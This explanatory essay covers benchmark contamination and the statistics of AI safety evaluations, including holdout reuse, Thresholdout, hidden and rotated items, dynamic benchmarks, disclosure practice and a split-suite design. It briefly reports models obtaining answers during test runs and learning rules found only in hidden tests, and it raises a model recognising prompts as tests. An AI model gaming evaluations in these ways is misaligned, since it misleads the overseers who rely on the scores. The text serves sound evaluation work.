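Keeping a test set private stops only direct contamination. This is one of five types that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish in *Benchmark Contamination*, based on what it takes to stop each one.

| Type | What reaches the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keeping the items out of training data |
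| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Checking sources, or writing items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Asking about matters unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Changing names, numbers and other details, or generating new items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolating the test, removing answers from its files and reviewing what the model did |

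OpenAI describes its tacit-knowledge set as uncontaminated because it wrote the questions in-house with a partner and never published them. This protects well against direct contamination, but it doesn't show that the facts behind the questions are missing from the training data. Other suites address more routes of contamination. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and had to change several steps of any that came from a publication. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling the published version. The newer ExploitBench items address temporal contamination because they use vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

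Distributional contamination is the hardest type to separate from real ability. A model may have practised so many similar questions that it solves new ones by following a template. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance on changes that should not affect a question's difficulty, such as renaming things, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions. A gap between the scores that is larger than chance would explain is evidence of contamination, though not proof. Acquired contamination, in which a model obtains answers during a test run, has already happened.

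Tests for dangerous capabilities are sometimes meant to detect whether a model knows the source material. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by counting prior access as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without the capability the score is supposed to measure. A model that has read the virology literature may be more useful to a novice as a result, so a high score on questions from that literature could be a fair warning, but it would be poor evidence that the model can design something new.

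Angulo and colleagues also checked what developers and evaluators disclose. Two outside coders examined the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% of the documents fully addressed direct contamination, none fully addressed the derivative type, and none addressed all five. 13% fully stated how much effort went into getting the model to perform well. A low score is hard to interpret without that information. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, and a document might include more detail about a later test than about its first. Even so, readers usually can't tell from a published score which routes the evaluators closed.

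Keeping the test secret also doesn't stop the people who hold it from reusing it adaptively, since they can still choose among candidate models by score.

### Clean results and rare harms

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards work, often with a set of harmful requests that the model refused. Such evidence raises a different statistical problem, because even a very low failure rate could matter if millions of people use the model.

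Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests, and the test consists of n independent requests. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an evaluator needs enough clean results to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. The table gives Kaur's results and the chance that a model with exactly that rate would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

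| True harm rate | Clean results needed | Chance of passing AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

AdvBench is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but nearly useless for ruling out a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

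Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite of 299 prompts could therefore support the claim that a model's harm rate is below 1% but be far too small to show which of two such models is safer.

These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variations of one request. If prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.1, a suite needs about 1.9 times as many prompts to provide the same information, or about 570 instead of 299. Kaur treats this correction as approximate.

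The calculation also assumes that nobody used the prompts to build the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests. On 299 fresh prompts, it should fail about nine times, and its chance of a clean result is about one in 9,000. The developer then trains the model on the nine failures and runs the same prompts again. If the training fixed only those nine prompts, the model is certain to pass, even though its harm rate on new requests is still 3%. A clean result, which would have been strong evidence on the first run, is now worthless. In practice, the training will probably fix some similar requests too, but the developer can't tell how many from the 299 old prompts.

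Choosing among finished models does less damage than training on the failures. If 20 models each have a harm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 299 prompts is 64%. Doubling the test to 597 prompts would bring that chance back to 5%. Once the developer has trained on the failures, no such simple correction exists, because the final model depends on the individual prompts.

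Benchmarks that developers can run before release are open to this kind of reuse. BioTIER has 249 prompts in its highest-risk category, all of which a model should refuse for ordinary users. If a developer had never used these prompts and its model refused them all, that result would put the failure rate on similar requests below about 1.2%. Marshall and colleagues plan to give developers access before release, and hope the benchmark will help developers decide what their models should refuse and what to leave out of training. Both uses are sensible, but a developer who used the prompts that way could no longer claim the 1.2% bound.

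The choice of items also affects comparisons on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's lead over those models therefore overstates how much safer it would be against attacks that weren't designed around their weaknesses. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attackers too. A much lower refusal rate on that half would suggest that Astra had learned to resist the attackers used in training more than attacks in general.

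## How to keep a fixed suite informative

Once a developer has used a suite's items to improve a model, the model's score on those items is weaker evidence of how it handles new ones. Researchers have proposed revealing less about each result, replacing the items, and disclosing how developers used the items. Each remedy has a drawback, and none of them corrects a suite that tests the wrong thing.

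### Revealing less about each result

One way to stop adaptive reuse is pre-registration, where researchers commit to an experiment before they see the data. Google Research considers this too restrictive for modern data analysis and prefers to let people adapt freely while limiting what they learn from the holdout. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to do this:

1. The organiser sets a threshold, for example four percentage points, adds random noise to it, and sets a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score.
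2. A researcher submits a classifier, and the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. It adds fresh noise to every comparison.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy plus noise. It then reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
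5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose a classifier scores 85% on the training set and 84% on the holdout. The algorithm will usually return 85%, so the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. If the next version scores 95% on the training set and still 84% on the holdout, the algorithm will return something like 84.6%, and the researcher learns that the improvement did not carry over to the holdout.

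The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that changing any one holdout item barely changes the probability of any answer. A researcher who sees only these answers can't learn much about individual items, and so can't fit a classifier to them. Without noise in the threshold, the researcher could find exactly where the answer changes and work out the holdout score from that.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout. When the analyst could access the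 holdout only through Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

This experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't demonstrate the guarantee, because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size and that the results depend on a preprocessing step that appears only in the code.

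### Why small suites gain little

The same paper calculates that Thresholdout, with a budget of one, needs about 3.7 million holdout items to guarantee answers to ten queries within five points with 90% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten fresh test sets would give the same guarantee with about 10,600 items in total.

For a suite of 300 items, the noise alone would make the answers useless. With a budget of one and a target error of five points, the proof requires noise averaging at least 13 points on each revealed score and 53 points on each comparison with the threshold. The required noise is inversely proportional to the number of items, and Google Research says the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of items. This kind of limited feedback therefore suits very large holdouts.

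Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that improved guarantees for noisy answers beat fresh test sets only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large. Their alternative, Guess and Check, uses one part of the data to guess each answer and its margin of error, and a second part to check the guess. A failed check reveals more about the second part, so the margins on later answers have to widen. When most guesses pass, the method can do much better than the worst-case guarantees. But no algorithm removes ordinary sampling error, and a model with 80% accuracy on 300 items has a standard error of 2.3 points.

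Small suites can benefit more from reporting only "pass" or "fail". *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes this for researchers who want to confirm one or a few hypotheses. Suppose a developer submits up to 20 models and stops at the first pass. Every earlier model got the same result, "fail", so the results could not have steered the developer towards particular items. The margin of error is therefore the same as for 20 models chosen in advance. With 300 items, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for a single model.

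If the organiser reports only pass or fail, a developer whose model fails doesn't know which requests the model handled badly and needs other items for diagnosis. Limited feedback also doesn't prevent contamination, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the prompts during the test.

### Hidden, replaced and generated items

The simplest way to refresh a suite is to hold back some items from the start. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has a public validation split, a hidden test of 500 items, and a reserve of 672 that will replace the hidden test if it leaks.

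Hidden items stay fresh only if developers can't practise on them. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private grader as the official test. Developers can use the results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name. If those prompts also count towards the official score, only part of that score comes from fresh prompts. Overfitting that added four points on the practised half would add about two points overall.

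A gap between public and hidden scores is also hard to interpret without other models for comparison. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 hidden ones. Contamination would raise the public score, so the public items were evidently harder. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests models' use of software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public half, and open-source models 3.8 points higher. Easier public tasks could explain an advantage that all the models share, but not the extra 4.6 points for OpenAI's models. *MCP-Atlas* calls the pattern an audit signal rather than evidence of contamination, because the comparison covers few models, in groups of uneven size.

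Organisers can also replace items regularly. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), AILuminate will rotate prompts when they stop distinguishing between models or when scores approach the maximum. This keeps the suite from saturating but requires a steady supply of good prompts from many contributors. It also makes the suite harder over time, so a lower score on a later version does not necessarily mean a model is less safe.

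Generating variants automatically takes less work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) regenerated altered versions of a time series forecasting benchmark ten times. The models' ranking didn't change on two of the three suites, and on the third the average correlation between rankings was 0.987. This shows that the variants are comparable with one another, but they may not remove overfitting. They all start from the same underlying series, so a model tuned to what they share would do well on every one.

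Keeping items secret or replacing them also does not change which task a benchmark tests. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six AI companies invest partly in response to benchmark scores. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and Dave and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

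### Telling harder items from overfitting

Suppose a model scores 80% on a suite's old items and 74% on newly written ones. The new items may be harder, or reuse may have inflated the old score. To tell which, the organiser can run a reference model on both sets, ideally one released before the old items existed, as Llama 3 8B was in the AIR-Bench comparison. Any difference beyond chance between such a model's two scores must come from the items.

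Suppose the reference model scored 60% on the old items. If it scores 52% on the new ones, greater difficulty can explain the newer model's whole drop, because both models fall by 0.20 on the probit scale used earlier for CIFAR-10. If the reference model instead scores 57%, greater difficulty should have lowered the newer model's score by about two points, which leaves four unexplained.

Those four points could still be due to chance. With 500 items in each set, the difference between the two models' drops has a standard error of about 4 points if their errors are independent, or 2.6 if they have a correlation of 0.6. Using many reference models would reduce the 2.6 towards 1.7.

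The choice of reference models matters as much as their number. If they have also trained on the old items, their scores will fall too, and the organiser will mistake overfitting for difficulty. The reference models should also cover a wide range of ability. According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a scale built from a panel of reference models measures poorly when a new model falls outside the panel's range, as the strongest new models often will.

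A new version of a benchmark can stretch the scale as well as shift it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) used seven systems to compare two versions of a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If one system's task length was double another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 2.6. Joining the two series without adjusting for this would overstate progress. Costa estimates that, for this measure, reliably detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

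Organisers can also link versions by keeping some old items in the new one. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives a method that carries the uncertainty of the link into later comparisons. In a reused suite, though, developers have had the longest time to tune to the retained items. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed group of old questions and reporting results on the new ones separately, so that a change of items is not presented as a change in the models.

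### When the test keeps chasing the model

Dynamic benchmarks go further than rotation. People search for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data, so the test changes as models improve. *Dynabench* (2021) presents this kind of collection as a way to find failures that nobody anticipated. But Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress can stall after only three rounds.

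In one model of dynamic benchmarking, developers train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the organiser mixes those cases into the data for the next round. The final classifier is a majority vote of the classifiers from all the rounds. If the starting data resemble the target population, three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε², which is roughly from 5% to 0.25%, ignoring constants.

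Each new classifier may still be wrong on a share ε of the mixed data, and those mistakes can fall on cases that earlier classifiers got right, so the error can remain at ε²/8 or more no matter how many rounds follow. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on a language task. They kept only examples that an initial model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the error still levelled off above zero. A more complicated design with nine rounds of annotation can reduce the error to order ε³.

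Wrong or disputed labels make things worse. No classifier can reliably predict random labels, so a search for classifier mistakes keeps finding randomly labelled cases, and they come to make up a large share of the data. This is a concern for safety suites because people often disagree about whether a request is harmful.

These results are about whether training on the new data keeps producing better models. They don't show that a score on fresh items is inaccurate. A developer can therefore use the search for failures to improve a model and still measure the result on items not used in the search.

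### Disclosing how a score came about

Outsiders can't interpret a score from even a well-designed suite without knowing how the developer used the suite. Suppose a developer tests several models that each have 90% population accuracy and make independent errors. On a fresh test of 300 items, the best of three should score about 1.5 points too high, and the best of 30 about 3.5 points too high. A published score of 93% is therefore weaker evidence if it is the best of 30, but readers can't know that unless the developer reports how many models it tried.

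Xu and colleagues estimate that top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high across 14 language model benchmarks. Their method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can't account for variants that developers tested and never reported. A useful disclosure would state:

- how many times the developer ran the suite, including on unfinished models;
- which variants it dropped, and their scores;
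- whether the results influenced later training or only the choice among finished models;
- who saw the items or the model's answers, and when.

Disclosing only the number of runs isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the developer trained on the failures. Disclosure also requires developers to give up some confidentiality, and outsiders would struggle to verify it. It helps readers discount an inflated score but doesn't let them work out the correct one.

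The last point in the list is easier to check when an independent party controls the items. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. This could protect the prompts during a test, but a model may still have been exposed to similar material beforehand. In the Terminal-Bench checks described earlier, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs that a model had learned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests.

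Evaluators can also commit to a decision rule before running any model, as AusClinBench did. Its rule uses the leading model's margin of error as well as its score. If the margin includes the cutoff, the evaluators add more items instead of giving a verdict. Committing in advance prevents them from choosing a convenient cutoff afterwards, though repeatedly adding items gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

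### A design for 1,000 items

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 prompts, and a model's score is the share that it handles safely. The organisation starts by grouping prompts that are variations of one request and keeping each group together, since otherwise developers could learn about the hidden prompts from the public ones. It then divides the groups at random within each type of harm:

| Part | Prompts | What the developer learns | Standard error at 90% |
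|---|---|---|---|
| Public development part | 200 | Everything, including the prompts | 2.1 points |
| Private part | 300 | Pass or fail for each candidate model | 1.7 points |
| Sealed part | 500 | One score, at the release decision | 1.3 points |

A single fresh test of all 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.9 points, so dividing the prompts reduces precision somewhat. The sealed part is the largest because the decision depends on it. If the prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, all these standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large.

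Suppose the pass mark is 93% on both hidden parts, and a developer has 20 candidates, each with a true score of 90%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one passes the private part. A candidate that passes by luck has only about a 1% chance of passing the sealed part. The private part is useful for screening candidates, but passing it is a poor reason to release one.

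The organiser records the exact private score and publishes it after the decision. Suppose the chosen model scored 97% on the public part, 91% on the private part and 90% on the sealed part. The seven-point gap between the public and sealed scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the organiser divided the prompts at random, the parts differ in difficulty only by chance, and no reference model is needed to interpret the gap. The developer has probably fitted the model to the public prompts, which is an acceptable use of a development part, but the sealed score of 90% should be the one that counts. The one-point gap between the private and sealed scores could easily be due to chance.

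If the private score had also been 97%, the most likely explanation would be a leak. The luckiest of 20 independent candidates would score only about three points too high on the private part, and a developer who sees only pass-or-fail answers has little else to exploit.

If all three scores are 97%, the developer probably hasn't overfitted to the public prompts by much more than three points. But the developer could have trained the model on many prompts in the same style, or the model could be recognising all three parts as tests. Either would raise all three scores together, so comparing them wouldn't detect either problem. Even a perfect score on the sealed part would only put the failure rate on similar prompts below about 0.6%.

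After the decision, the sealed prompts can join the public part, and the organisation needs 500 new ones for the next release. The new prompts won't come from the same random division, so the organisation has to run reference models on both the old and new sealed parts before comparing scores across releases. If 500 new prompts per release is too expensive, it could split the original sealed part into halves of 250 and use one for each of two decisions, each with a standard error of 1.9 points.
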